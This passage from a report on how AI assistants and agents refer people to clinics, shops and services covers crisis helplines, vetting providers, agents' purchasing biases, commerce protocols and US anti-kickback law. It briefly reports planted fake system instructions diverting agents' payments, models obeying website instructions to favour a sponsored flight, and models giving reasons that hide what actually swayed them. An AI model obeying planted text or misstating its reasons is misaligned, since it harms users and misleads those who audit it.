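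In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined when models refer people at all. They wrote 840 messages covering 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety, each at four levels of severity, and sent them to eight models. They used the guidelines for mental health first aid as a rough standard. These guidelines teach ordinary people to support someone in distress and direct them to a professional when symptoms last or disrupt daily life, so referrals should become more common as symptoms get worse.

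All the models referred users far more often once a message mentioned even a mild symptom, such as tossing and turning in bed, but they differed widely in how they responded to more severe symptoms. They chose more sensibly where to send users, with physical symptoms such as dizziness leading more often to general healthcare, and emotional ones to mental health professionals and helplines. Referrals fell substantially when the researchers told the models to play a fictional character. The characters came from Character.AI, where each had more than 100 million chats, which means many people use chatbots this way.

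Smaller apps have a worse record. Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University sent 29 chatbots a series of increasingly alarming messages. According to the university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, more than half gave only marginally sufficient answers, nearly half gave inadequate ones, and the biggest problem was giving the correct emergency number. A later review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reports that 14 of the 29 (48.28%) failed entirely to direct users to emergency services. The review may be describing the failure too specifically, because the university's account applies "nearly half" to inadequate answers in general.

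*Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* scored apps on their hotline and emergency information, and the best got 6 out of 13. In the app Youper, several hotline links did nothing when testers tapped them, one opened Wikipedia's list of crisis lines, and another set off a browser security warning. The app Ash sent people to Find a Helpline, an outside directory that shows which services are open at that moment. No other app gave opening hours. Ash's approach keeps the numbers current, but the app has no fallback if the directory goes down.

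A wrong number for a helpline matters more than a wrong number for a shop. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) argues that a closed or non-existent helpline can deepen a person's distress and erode trust. Someone who finally calls and gets a dead line may not try another helpline.

Developers who build an app on a leading model can't assume that they get the safeguards in that model's consumer app. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 30 suicide-related questions, each 100 times through the public app and 100 times through the developer interface. The models directly answered the most dangerous questions 4.6% of the time in the apps and 24.8% of the time through the developer interface. The gap suggests that part of the protection lies in software around the model,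 which another company would have to build itself. It doesn't measure missing referrals, because a direct answer can still include a crisis line.

### Vetting one knee clinic

Suppose a patient in the United States asks for a clinic, and the assistant is about to name Riverside. Public sources can settle some of the four checks, but each source is incomplete, and they go out of date in different ways.

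| Source | What it can establish | How it fails or goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's website | The clinic's own phone number, address and staff list | Pages often stay online after a surgeon leaves or the clinic closes |
| The state medical board's register | That a named doctor holds a licence in that state | The licence may expire or the board may suspend it after the system copied the entry |
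| A certifying board's directory | That the doctor trained and passed examinations in a specialty | Certification can lapse, and boards with similar names have different standards |
| The insurer's directory | That the clinic has a contract with the insurer | Contracts end and clinics stop taking new patients before anyone corrects the entry |
| The disciplinary record | That a board has acted against the doctor | Investigations can take years, and pending complaints are usually not public |

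The medical register lists doctors rather than clinics, so the assistant would have to find out which surgeons work at Riverside and look up each one, without confusing doctors who share a name. A valid licence would still be little evidence that a surgeon specializes in knees, because a US medical licence is not limited to one specialty. Gupta and colleagues advise patients to check the certifying board's directory or use the state medical board's resources, and the assistant could do the same before it names anyone.

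Insurers' directories are probably the weakest of these sources. In 2023, staff of the US Senate Finance Committee called 120 mental health providers listed in the directories of private Medicare plans and could get an appointment only 18% of the time. Since 2022, federal law has required many health plans to verify their entries at least every 90 days, but even full compliance would leave errors because details can change between checks. With a check every 90 days, entries would be 45 days old on average. If 2% of clinics changed their phone number, staff or contracts each month, about 3% of entries would be wrong at any time, or roughly one of the town's forty knee clinics.

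A surgeon with an empty disciplinary record may be careful, may be new, or may have patients who complained without result. An assistant can report that it found no public disciplinary action against the surgeon, but it shouldn't describe this as "an excellent record".

Public sources can't settle whether a provider suits a particular patient, because that also depends on the patient's insurer, how far they can travel and what they have already tried. The assistant needs to ask about these things, and it needs to ask about urgency before it looks for a clinic. Someone with a fever and a suddenly hot, swollen knee may have an infection and needs care the same day, so an appointment in three weeks would be a bad referral even if the clinic were fully vetted.

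A vetted answer might read: "One option is Riverside Knee Clinic. The state board listed Dr Lee's licence as active on December 1. Your insurer's directory included the clinic in October. You can call to confirm that it takes your plan." The dates help the patient see which facts may have changed. Calling is a good final check if the number comes from the clinic's own website or the insurer, not from a page that copied it.

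### Whom should an assistant name?

The safest rule for the operator is to name no one, because an assistant that never names a shop can't recommend a fake one. Another test by the same marketing agency shows how accurate a cautious assistant can be. Seer Interactive's *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* reports that when the agency asked about itself, Claude was right in 98% of the answers it gave. It gave no answer 46% of the time, and often sent the user to the agency's website instead.

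That works because the user already knew which company to ask about. A patient looking for someone to treat a bad knee has no such website to visit. Many will turn to a search engine, which is where the man in Willison's story found the scam number, and others will do nothing. In a crisis, giving no referral may do more harm than giving an imperfect one, and under mental health first aid guidelines, helpers should offer resources even to someone who hesitates to accept them.

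An assistant that points to an official register avoids favouring any provider and leaves the job of keeping the list current to the body responsible for it. But the patient then has to choose from everyone with a licence, without learning who treats knees, has an appointment available or takes their insurance. Most shops aren't covered by any register. The assistant also has to give the register's correct address, and the login tests show that it may not.

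Another rule is to give several names and state the criteria, such as "the five nearest clinics in your insurer's network with Saturday appointments". The patient can see what the list is based on and object to it. However, the results from Gillani and Baig show that a model can state one reason for a choice and respond to another. To ensure that the list follows the stated criteria, an operator could have ordinary software filter and sort the clinics and let the model only describe the result. The choice of criteria would still matter, because a safeguard such as a minimum of fifty reviews would exclude clinics that opened recently.

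The strictest rule that still lets an AI name providers is to name only verified ones. *HalluDetect* (2025) describes a simple form of this rule for a legal chatbot from India. The instructions for checking the chatbot's answers treat any phone number or address missing from the source text as an error, except for the National Consumer Helpline, which the chatbot must include in every response. This stops the model from making up numbers, but the source text itself may contain a false one, so the operator also has to control which sources are allowed.

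Verification costs money, and someone has to decide which providers to verify first. Large hospital groups can send an operator clean, current data on all their doctors, while a physiotherapist who works alone may not know that the scheme exists. If only thirty of forty clinics are verified, the other ten disappear from the answers even if they are just as good. An operator could also start charging for verification, and payment would then again affect which providers are named. OpenAI's approval process for medical advertisers can't replace verification because it covers only ads.

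Treating verification as all or nothing is part of the problem for small and new providers. A licence check is the same for a surgeon who started last month as for one with 400 reviews, and it takes little effort where the register is online. An assistant could require a valid licence for any clinic it names and report everything else as known or unknown, for example "opened in October, no reviews yet, insurance not confirmed". Some patients would skip that clinic, but others would choose it if it could see them this week.

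The right check depends on the request. For shops, checking identity prevents the most harm, because a buyer can compare the goods but often can't recognise a copied website. For doctors, lawyers and lenders, a current licence should be the minimum, and several names with criteria for choosing among them would usually serve people better than one name or none. In an emergency, comparing options would delay help, so the operator should keep a short list of numbers for each country, test them regularly and have software show the right one rather than relying on the model to generate it.

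## When an agent chooses and pays

A patient who gets a clinic's name from an assistant can still look the clinic up before booking. They may lose that chance if they delegate the booking to an agent. The patient states a goal, such as "book me a knee appointment next week for under $200", and the agent chooses the clinic, books the appointment and pays. The patient may not learn the clinic's name until after the purchase.

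Full delegation is still less common than the marketing suggests. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Perplexity and retailers such as Gap and Walmart let people buy inside AI chats. But according to Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026), published the same month, security checks, missing standards and retailers' policies made it hard for customers to get an agent to complete a purchase. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, based on a survey in the US, UK and Canada, finds a gap between what vendors say their agents can do and what consumers will allow. In AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, OpenAI's agent Operator shopped for a laptop, flights and groceries but needed the writer's approval before spending anything.

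### Choosing a clinic by choosing a booking service

An agent makes several choices before it picks a provider, and the user sees few of them. Qiu and Mei trace these choices through OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and find similar designs in the developer kits of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each choice could favour Riverside Knee Clinic.

| Step in the run | What the system settles | How it could favour Riverside |
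|---|---|---|
| Assembling the context | Which instructions, memories and tool descriptions the model reads | A saved note says that the user likes Riverside |
| Choosing a tool | Which booking service the agent calls | Riverside appears on only one service, and the agent calls that one |
| Searching | Filters, sort order and number of results | A default filter hides clinics without an online calendar |
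| Picking and reporting | Which result the agent books and what it tells the user | The agent mentions Riverside's early appointment but not its fee |
| Saving to memory | What the agent carries into later conversations | The next search starts from Riverside |
| Acting on a schedule | Whether the agent suggests something unprompted | Six months later it proposes a check-up at Riverside |

The choice of tool can matter more than everything after it. Qiu and Mei break the probability of a recommendation down by tool, which for a clinic amounts to this:

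P(clinic booked) = sum over services of P(agent calls the service) × P(service returns the clinic) × P(agent picks the clinic)

Suppose two clinics, Riverside and Lakeside, are each listed on a different booking service. The agent calls Riverside's service for 90% of requests and Lakeside's for the other 10%. Each service returns its clinic in half of the searches it receives, and the agent books a returned clinic 40% of the time. Then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18% of requests end in a booking at Riverside, and 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2% end in one at Lakeside. The ninefold gap comes entirely from which service the agent calls, because the other two rates are the same for both clinics.

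A search engine that favours its own travel site may push a rival down the page, but users can still scroll to it. An agent that calls Expedia and never calls Booking.com leaves out everything that only Booking.com offers. Qiu and Mei describe this as total foreclosure, as opposed to partial foreclosure in search. The user sees a sensible choice among Expedia's hotels and has no reason to suspect that the agent never checked Booking.com.

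This can happen without any payment. A developer may have connected only one service because each connection takes work. The model may also favour one service over others. *BiasBusters* (2025) gave models several tools that did the same job and found that the models favoured some over others. Most tended to favour the same tools, though the older GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA differed more. If that holds for booking services, a patient who asks a second agent may get the same service.

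### Eight products on a page

The most detailed experiments on how agents choose come from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues. They built a mock online shop called ACES, which showed eight products in two rows of four. The products came from Amazon and covered eight categories, including toothpaste, office lamps and washing machines. An agent searched the shop, received a screenshot and had to buy one item. The researchers shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and attached tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random.

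They ran simple checks on seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and studied the newest from each company in detail, with nearly 4,000 choices per model. They then estimated a number β for each feature, which converts a product's starting share p into a new share:

new share = p × e^β ÷ (1 − p + p × e^β)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag had a β of 1.06, enough to raise the agent's chance of buying a product from, for example, 10% to 24.3%.

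| Model | Share with "Sponsored" tag, from 10% | Share with "Overall Pick" tag, from 10% | Price rise offset by moving from the second row to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | About 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | About 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | 17% |

With two of the three models, a seller could roughly double its price and keep its sales if the shop moved its product up one row. Position within a row also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Moving it to the top left corner instead raised the rate by only half as much.

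The penalty for "Sponsored" applies when a product's position stays the same, but sellers buy ads mainly to get a better position, which can outweigh the penalty. On these estimates, an ad that moved a product from the second row to the first would raise its share with Claude Sonnet 4 from 10% to roughly 23%, even after the penalty. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share would reach only about 11%.

The "Overall Pick" tag is harder to judge because a shop's endorsement may reflect good sales and few returns, and people respond to such badges too. In this test the tag carried no information, yet it more than quadrupled a product's share of Gemini's choices. A shop could use the tag to sell more of its own brand without paying for an ad or labelling one.

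Allouah and colleagues also tested whether a seller could gain by rewriting its description. They picked one product in each category and had GPT-4.1 revise its text to appeal to the agent without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when the agent was Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, while a few had very large effects, up to 23.6 points for a phone cover. The other sellers did not respond in the experiment, and the gains might shrink if they all did.

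The agents improved most at simple price comparison. When eight listings were identical except that one cost 1% less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one 63.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 only 0.5%. Progress on ratings was less steady. When one listing was rated 0.1 higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials, compared with 6.7% for the older Sonnet 3.7. Some models identified the better offer but rejected it in favor of the "standard" price or rating.

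The position effects persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a screenshot. Telling the agents to ignore position did little. When told to put price first, they became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by endorsements, though some position effect remained.

The models in the detailed tests date from 2025, and the researchers left out models that reason at length before answering. A later poster by the same team, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It reports that both kinds of tag had effects in the same directions as before, and that position effects still differed between models. So a shop can't cancel the position effect for all agents by rearranging its page. The researchers also found that a model update can shift sales among products that haven't changed, so a seller may suddenly lose customers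 without learning why.

ACES had no human shoppers for comparison. The MIT Media Lab built ABxLab, a tool that edits a web page just before the agent sees it, and used it to run over 80,000 shopping experiments on 17 agents, with a human baseline. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, conclude that agents' choices are strongly biased, even though agents lack the limits on attention and memory that help explain human biases. In a different set of decision tasks, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* found that cues that shift people's choices slightly can shift models' choices a lot, for better or worse.

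### When the business also has an agent

Clinics and plumbers may soon use their own agents to answer customers' agents. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated such a market at Microsoft, with fictional Mexican restaurants and building contractors. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, messaged their agents, received offers and paid for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

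The researchers scored each purchase as value × fit − price, where fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set the value at twice the average price, so a job that costs $200 on average has a value of $400. An agent that pays $180 to a contractor who meets every requirement gains its customer $220. If it pays $150 to a contractor who lacks something the customer required, such as a background-checked crew, the customer loses $150.

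GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total when they were given the three best-matching businesses. When the agents had to search for themselves, the leading models did worse, but still better than if they had always bought from the cheapest business with the right items. They did better because they asked about details missing from the listings, such as parking.

When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but that didn't improve its choices.

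The agents also tended to take the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted it 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely chose the third. The customer loses out only when a better offer arrives later, so these rates alone don't measure the loss. Bansal and colleagues suspect that taking the first offer partly explains the bad results with long lists. A clinic dealing with such agents would gain more from replying faster than from hiring a better surgeon.

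Some businesses in the simulation falsely claimed awards, made up reviews or planted text that imitated system instructions, including a false report of a rival's E. coli outbreak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but GPT-4o and two small open-weight models did not, and planted instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

For services that real companies sell, the closest evidence from 2026 is a flight-booking test by Wu and colleagues. Most models in the test favoured an expensive sponsored flight when the website's instructions encouraged it. The models mostly just recommended flights, although Shopifreaks presents the result as a finding about shopping agents. If they had had access to a credit card, the same preference would have led them to buy the sponsored ticket.

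### What the agent and the merchant exchange

Agents need a common order format to buy from thousands of shops. OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol both provide one, and they work in broadly the same way. The merchant supplies product, price and stock data. The agent sends the chosen items and a delivery address, and the merchant replies with the total, including tax and shipping. Once the user approves, the agent passes on a payment credential, which may work only for that merchant and amount. The merchant then accepts or declines the order and reports on its progress.

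Google has a separate protocol for payment, developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It uses digitally signed records of what the user authorised, which Google calls Mandates. If a shop charges $90 for an order that the user approved at $60, the record should settle the dispute. The record would not help a user who approved $60 for a knee brace that another shop sold for $40.

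The order messages have to include the merchant and the terms, but not why the agent chose that merchant or which others it passed over. Users depend on the operator for that information. When OpenAI announced Instant Checkout in September 2025, it said that it gave no preference to products available through the feature. It also said that, among merchants selling the same product, its ranking considered availability, price, quality, whether the merchant was the primary seller and whether Instant Checkout was enabled. A shop could therefore gain an advantage by supporting the checkout that also earned OpenAI a fee. This may be reasonable, since a working checkout saves the user trouble, but the user couldn't tell how much Instant Checkout had affected the choice. According to Crazy Egg's *We Tested 120+ AI Shopping Prompts*, OpenAI discontinued the feature five months after launch.

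### Will agents protect consumers by comparing everything?

The best argument for delegation is that an agent can compare many providers with very little effort. Few patients will phone forty clinics, but an agent could ask all forty about fees and waiting times in minutes. It doesn't get tired or embarrassed, and it could ignore how polished a clinic's website looks. If enough patients used such agents, clinics would have to compete on price and quality. The argument assumes that the agent can see the whole market, weighs the offers sensibly, waits for the good ones and has accurate information about what the patient wants.

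Sellers have some control over what an agent sees. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) models a shop that decides which products to make available to an AI, which then ranks them and shows the customer the top few. Suppose the shop earns $3, $15 and $20 on three knee braces. The AI shows one of them, picking them in the proportions 3:2:1, and the customer buys whatever it shows. The shop earns an average of (3 × 3 + 2 × 15 + 1 × 20) ÷ 6 = $9.83. If it hides the first brace, which the AI shows most often, it earns an average of (2 × 15 + 1 × 20) ÷ 3 = $16.67. Real customers can leave without buying, which limits what the shop gains by hiding products, but an agent that compares everything in the catalogue it is given would not detect the omission. Agents may not see shops and clinics at all if they support no protocol or online booking.

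The data can also be wrong. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained that shopping agents often show incorrect prices and delivery estimates, as Fortune (2025) reports. He was talking about rivals' products, but an agent that compares out-of-date prices can pick the wrong shop even if it reasons well.

The evidence on how well agents weigh offers is mixed. Recent models in the ACES tests nearly always found the cheapest of eight otherwise identical products. But when products varied in several ways at once, as clinics always do, the same models let a product's row on the page outweigh a large price difference. An operator could reduce this problem by having the agent compare the options several times in shuffled order and keep the one that wins most often.

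The rush to accept the first offer looks easier to fix. Ordinary software could collect offers until a deadline and then pass them to the model together. Bansal and colleagues used simple agents without such a rule, so their results are more a warning about careless design than evidence of a limit on what agents can do. A deadline alone may not fix the drop in scores with longer lists, because the agents also made poor choices about whom to contact.

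The hardest assumption to defend is that the user can state the goal. *Beyond expert users* (2026) points out that first-time buyers rarely know everything that will matter to them until they look at real options. A patient may ask for the earliest appointment, then read about three clinics and discover that one offers physiotherapy on site. An agent that books the appointment on its own skips the step where the patient would have learned this.

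A long interview beforehand helps somewhat. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude asked volunteers what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what negotiating style, then turned the answers into instructions for agents that traded real goods on their behalf. People know a lot about their own belongings, but someone with their first knee injury can't answer equivalent questions about surgeons.

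The argument for delegation is therefore strongest for things like printer paper, where the buyer knows the product and chooses mostly on price. For a clinic, an agent could gather facts from all forty and bring back a few, which would keep most of the benefit of easy comparison and leave the choice to the patient. Bartholomew (2026), in *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, worries more broadly that automated buying could erode the economic, psychological and social benefits of shopping on one's own terms. That seems a real loss for clothes or books, but few people will miss comparing clinics' cancellation policies.

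### Confirming, recording and cancelling

A patient who typed "book me a knee appointment" has agreed to see a clinic, but not to a specific purchase, such as a $180 appointment at Riverside with a $50 fee for cancelling late. The agent should therefore stop before it pays and show the patient the provider, the total price and how to cancel. It should also say how widely it searched, for example: "I searched one booking service, which lists 22 clinics in town. Six had appointments under $200. Lakeside costs $160 but has nothing before Friday." The patient could then ask for a wider search or take the cheaper appointment.

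People who have to approve every purchase will soon do so without reading the details. A user might reasonably let an agent reorder the same toothpaste up to a monthly limit, but have it ask before buying anything expensive, non-refundable or from a new provider. Bansal and colleagues also favour human control for high-stakes transactions, with more autonomy as agents prove reliable. Medical appointments should require approval even when they are cheap, because a low price doesn't mean a bad choice would do little harm.

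The record of a purchase should list the services the agent called, the filters it applied, the offers it received and any saved memory it used. Software should log these details as the agent works, because a model's own account of its reasons is less reliable. Gillani and Baig found that models influenced by doctors' names almost never mentioned the names. One record can show that the agent never considered Lakeside, but not whether it usually leaves Lakeside out. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the same request can produce different recommendations each time, so auditors would need many records. Users could agree to share theirs with the personal details removed.

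The right to cancel depends on the purchase and the country. EU consumers can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but not if it is healthcare or a hotel room for fixed dates. The United States has no general right to return something bought online, though airlines must let customers cancel or hold a booking for free for 24 hours if they book at least a week before the flight. Where the law gives no right to cancel, an agent can often keep the option open by preferring providers with free cancellation or by holding an appointment until the patient confirms. It is still unsettled who pays for a mistake that nobody can reverse.

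If the agent sent Riverside a description of the patient's knee and medical history, the clinic still has it after the patient cancels and gets a refund. The agent should therefore send only what a booking requires until the patient has approved the clinic. If the agent also saved Riverside as the patient's clinic when it made the booking, cancelling should delete that note. Otherwise, the agent may suggest Riverside again next year.

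## Paid referrals in medicine, law and finance

An agent that books a patient into Riverside Knee Clinic could collect a fee from the clinic. Hotels and shoe shops can generally pay such fees as long as the agent's operator tells the customer. US law often bans them when the business is a clinic, law firm or mortgage lender, even if the operator tells the customer.

### Why disclosure is not enough in these fields

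Supporters of a ban reason roughly as follows:

1. Patients, legal clients and borrowers often can't judge the quality of a service, even after they have used it.
2. A bad choice can cost them their health, their case or their home.
3. They therefore rely on whoever refers them, and expect that person to have chosen on merit.
4. A fee that depends on the referral gives the referrer a reason to choose someone else.
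5. Disclosure tells people about the fee, but not whom the referrer would have named without it.
6. The law should therefore forbid the fee.

Such a fee can reward worse care. Suppose an insurer pays $10,000 for a knee operation at any clinic. Riverside spends $7,000 on each operation, while Lakeside spends $9,000 because its surgeons are more experienced and it offers longer aftercare. Riverside can pay up to $3,000 for a referral without losing money, and Lakeside only $1,000. A referrer who sends patients to the highest bidder will send them to Riverside, which spends less on their care. Riverside might be more efficient, but most patients couldn't tell whether its lower spending reflected efficiency or worse care.

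The US housing market had a similar problem. In an advisory opinion in the Federal Register (2023), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) calls it "reverse competition". Companies that sold services to home buyers competed for referrals from estate agents and lenders instead of for the buyers. Congress banned payments for these referrals in 1974, partly because the payments pushed up the cost of buying a home.

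The main defense of paid matching is that it makes it easier for customers and providers to find each other. A newly opened clinic, for example, can buy introductions and pay only for those that bring in a patient. The Mortgage Bankers Association argues that paying someone to connect a buyer with a seller would be acceptable in almost any other industry, and it wants Congress to adapt the mortgage rules to the way people now shop.

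This is a good reason to pay for matching, but not to let the payment decide the match. If all forty knee clinics in a town paid the same fee, a matching service could cover its costs without favouring any of them. But it would still earn nothing by telling a patient to wait a month to see whether the knee improves. The reply is stronger for mortgages, where borrowers can compare interest rates and fees on paper, than for addiction treatment, where families often choose in a crisis.

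### How treatment centres bought patients

Federal laws passed in 2008 and 2010 extended insurance coverage for addiction treatment, which made well-insured patients very valuable to treatment centres. Operators of helplines and websites that looked like neutral directories sold callers to the centres, and brokers recruited patients in person. In South Florida, some centres paid the owners of recovery homes for patients, so both could profit when a resident relapsed. Kenneth Chatman, who ran treatment centres and recovery homes there, was sentenced in May 2017 to more than 27 years in prison.

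In September 2017, after an investigation by The Verge, Google stopped selling ads on many searches for addiction treatment in the United States. In July 2018, it began accepting ads again from centres vetted by LegitScript, a certification company. That month, a House committee questioned executives from the industry. One of their companies, American Addiction Centers, owned directory websites and had its own staff answer the sites' helplines.

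Congress passed the Eliminating Kickbacks in Recovery Act (EKRA) in October 2018. According to BKLW's *EKRA After Schena*, the Act "detonated" the business models of treatment referral networks and gave the networks little guidance on how to comply. A companion law let the FTC seek fines for deception about addiction treatment. The agency first used it in 2022 against R360, which had claimed to send callers to centres carefully selected by experts. The settlement included a $3.8 million penalty, which R360 did not have to pay because it lacked the money.

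The trade continues. Google's certification removed many bad advertisers, but it can't ensure that every later ad is honest. In January 2025, the FTC sued Evoke Wellness, alleging that its search ads impersonated other treatment centres.

An AI assistant could do the same as these helplines without needing a call centre. A parent who asks it where their son can get help would probably take the answer as neutral advice, as the helplines' callers did.

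### What triggers each rule

The rules on referral fees vary by provider and by who pays for the service, so a fee that is legal for one business can be a crime for another.

| Rule | When it applies | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Kickback Statute | A federal programme such as Medicare may pay for the care | Knowingly and willfully paying or taking anything of value for a referral |
| EKRA | The provider is an addiction-treatment facility, recovery home or laboratory, and public or private insurance may pay | Paying to induce a referral, or taking payment for one |
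| Florida's Patient Brokering Act | A health provider pays for patients, whoever covers the treatment | Commissions, kickbacks and split fees for referrals |
| Professional rules for lawyers | A lawyer pays someone for a recommendation | Payments beyond reasonable advertising costs and a few other exceptions |
| Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (RESPA) | The service is part of getting most kinds of home loan | Giving or taking anything of value for a referral under an agreement |

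Most of these rules apply even if the referrer has no professional licence, so an operator that takes a kickback from a clinic can break the law, as can the clinic that pays it. Many people with bad knees are over 65 and covered by Medicare, so Riverside would have to take the Anti-Kickback Statute seriously. Violating it can bring up to ten years in prison.

Federal regulations protect some referral services from prosecution under that statute. To qualify, a service must accept every provider that meets its qualifications and charge them all equally, based only on its running costs. It must also tell patients how it selects providers and whether those providers pay it. An assistant could in principle work this way, but one that auctioned the top place would not qualify.

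Morgan Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Ruling Confirms Strength of the Eliminating Kickbacks in Recovery Act* (2025) explains that EKRA also covers services billed to private insurers. The National Law Review adds that EKRA gives employers less freedom in how they pay their own marketing staff. In general, the staff's pay may not vary with the number of people they refer or the amount the provider bills.

The leading EKRA case is *United States v. Schena*, which a federal appeals court decided in July 2025. Mark Schena owned a laboratory and paid marketers a commission to bring in allergy tests. Steptoe's *United States v. Schena* reports that EKRA covers payments to marketing intermediaries even if they pass no money to doctors. Schena received 96 months in prison for this and other frauds and had to pay more than $24 million in restitution, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Ninth Circuit Applies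 EKRA to Marketing Intermediaries*.

But the court did not treat a commission as illegal in itself. It held that to "induce" a referral means to cause it wrongfully, and it relied on evidence that the marketers had misled doctors about the tests. BKLW calls the meaning of "induce" the most important open question. An operator that earned commissions on accurate answers could argue that it had misled nobody, but a prosecutor could reply that users assume the answer is impartial advice.

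Lawyers answer to state rules, most of which follow the American Bar Association's model. A lawyer may buy advertising and pay the usual charges of a nonprofit or officially approved referral service. The official comments also allow a lawyer to buy leads online, but not from a company that recommends the lawyer. The company also must not give the impression that nobody paid it, or that it analysed the person's legal problem before choosing a lawyer. An AI assistant that named a lawyer after a user described the details of an eviction would almost inevitably give the impression that it had analysed the problem.

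California requires lawyer referral services to be certified by the State Bar. In 2019, a California appeals court ruled that the website LegalMatch needed certification because it sent potential clients to lawyers, even if it exercised no judgement about their legal problems. The statute's main provision does not mention payment, so someone could argue that an AI assistant that regularly names lawyers for free also needs certification. No court seems to have decided this, and the assistant's operator would reply that referring clients to lawyers isn't its purpose.

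### Advertising or referral

A clinic that buys a billboard pays the same amount whether or not anyone turns up, and the billboard's owner makes no recommendation. A broker who tells a patient to "go to Riverside" and collects $500 when they enrol is recommending a specific provider for a fee that depends on the patient enrolling. Online services often fall in between. Regulators look at how the business calculates the fee and whether the service presents its options neutrally.

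US regulators sometimes allow a fee per patient, as in the case of the doctor-booking website Zocdoc. The office of the US health department's inspector general traditionally disfavoured fees per click because they can encourage unnecessary care. In 2019 it accepted them for Zocdoc's online directory because of the safeguards, according to Jones Day's *OIG Approves Online Directory’s Per-Click Fees, Signaling Growing Acceptance of Healthcare Technology* (2019). In a second opinion in 2023, it also approved a fee for each new patient who books, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *OIG Approves Online Platform’s Per-Booking Fees*.

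Both opinions found that the payments fell under the Anti-Kickback Statute but posed little risk. G2 Intelligence's *OIG Sheds Light on Kickback Implications of Online Healthcare Directories* gives some of the reasons. Providers bid to advertise on certain search terms, but the advertising fees did not depend on a user's insurance or on whether the user booked. Such an opinion protects only the company that requested it, so an AI operator that copied Zocdoc's prices couldn't rely on Zocdoc's approval.

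Under California's ban on referral fees for health professionals, paying a website for advertising or appointment booking does not count as paying for a referral as long as the website does not recommend or endorse a specific professional. An ad card below an AI answer might meet that condition, but a sentence such as "Dr Lee at Riverside would be my pick" would not.

The CFPB's opinion on mortgage comparison sites gives the most detailed test. A site takes an illegal referral fee when it uses or presents information about lenders in a non-neutral way that steers the borrower, and is paid at least partly for that steering. For example, a site is neutral if it ranks lenders from lowest to highest annual cost, but not if it calls the highest bidder the borrower's "best match".

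Several of the opinion's other examples would fit an assistant with little change:

- A site gives every lender's phone number but links only to those that pay more. An assistant could do the same in a list of five.
- Lenders take turns in the top place while borrowers believe the site has matched them to their needs. If the lenders pay for the chance to appear there, the fee is illegal even when all of them pay the same.
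- A returning borrower sees only the lender that ranked first last time, because that lender paid for this. An agent's saved memory could have the same effect.
- The site calls a borrower, says they will be "in good hands", and transfers them to whichever lender responded first. An agent could make the same transfer inside a chat.

A "sponsored" label doesn't excuse a paid placement if the page still implies that the lender earned its rank. The CFPB also doesn't accept a complex algorithm as an excuse, because it expects companies to know whether their own platforms are neutral. An operator therefore could not defend itself by saying that nobody knows exactly why a language model chose one lender.

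In earlier guidance cited in the opinion, the CFPB distinguishes marketing to a wide audience from a referral directed at a particular person. An AI answer looks much more like a referral because it is written for one user from that user's details. An ad chosen to fit the conversation is harder to classify because it is more personal than a newspaper ad but less of a recommendation than an answer.

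The opinion is still in force, but the CFPB is doing less to enforce the law behind it. The bureau withdrew nearly 70 guidance documents in May 2025, though Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed the mortgage opinion as active in April 2026. The withdrawn documents included a 2024 circular about steering by digital intermediaries, which covered financial products in general. The bureau had also dropped its case against Rocket Homes, a property company it had accused of giving estate agents kickbacks for steering buyers to an affiliated lender.

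Borrowers can still sue under RESPA for three times what they paid for the service. National Mortgage Professional's *Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (RESPA)* lists a July 2026 class action accusing Rocket Mortgage of steering borrowers to more expensive loans. It also lists a 2025 suit by Pennsylvania's attorney general against six mortgage brokerages over alleged kickbacks.

### A rehabilitation clinic, a law firm and a lender

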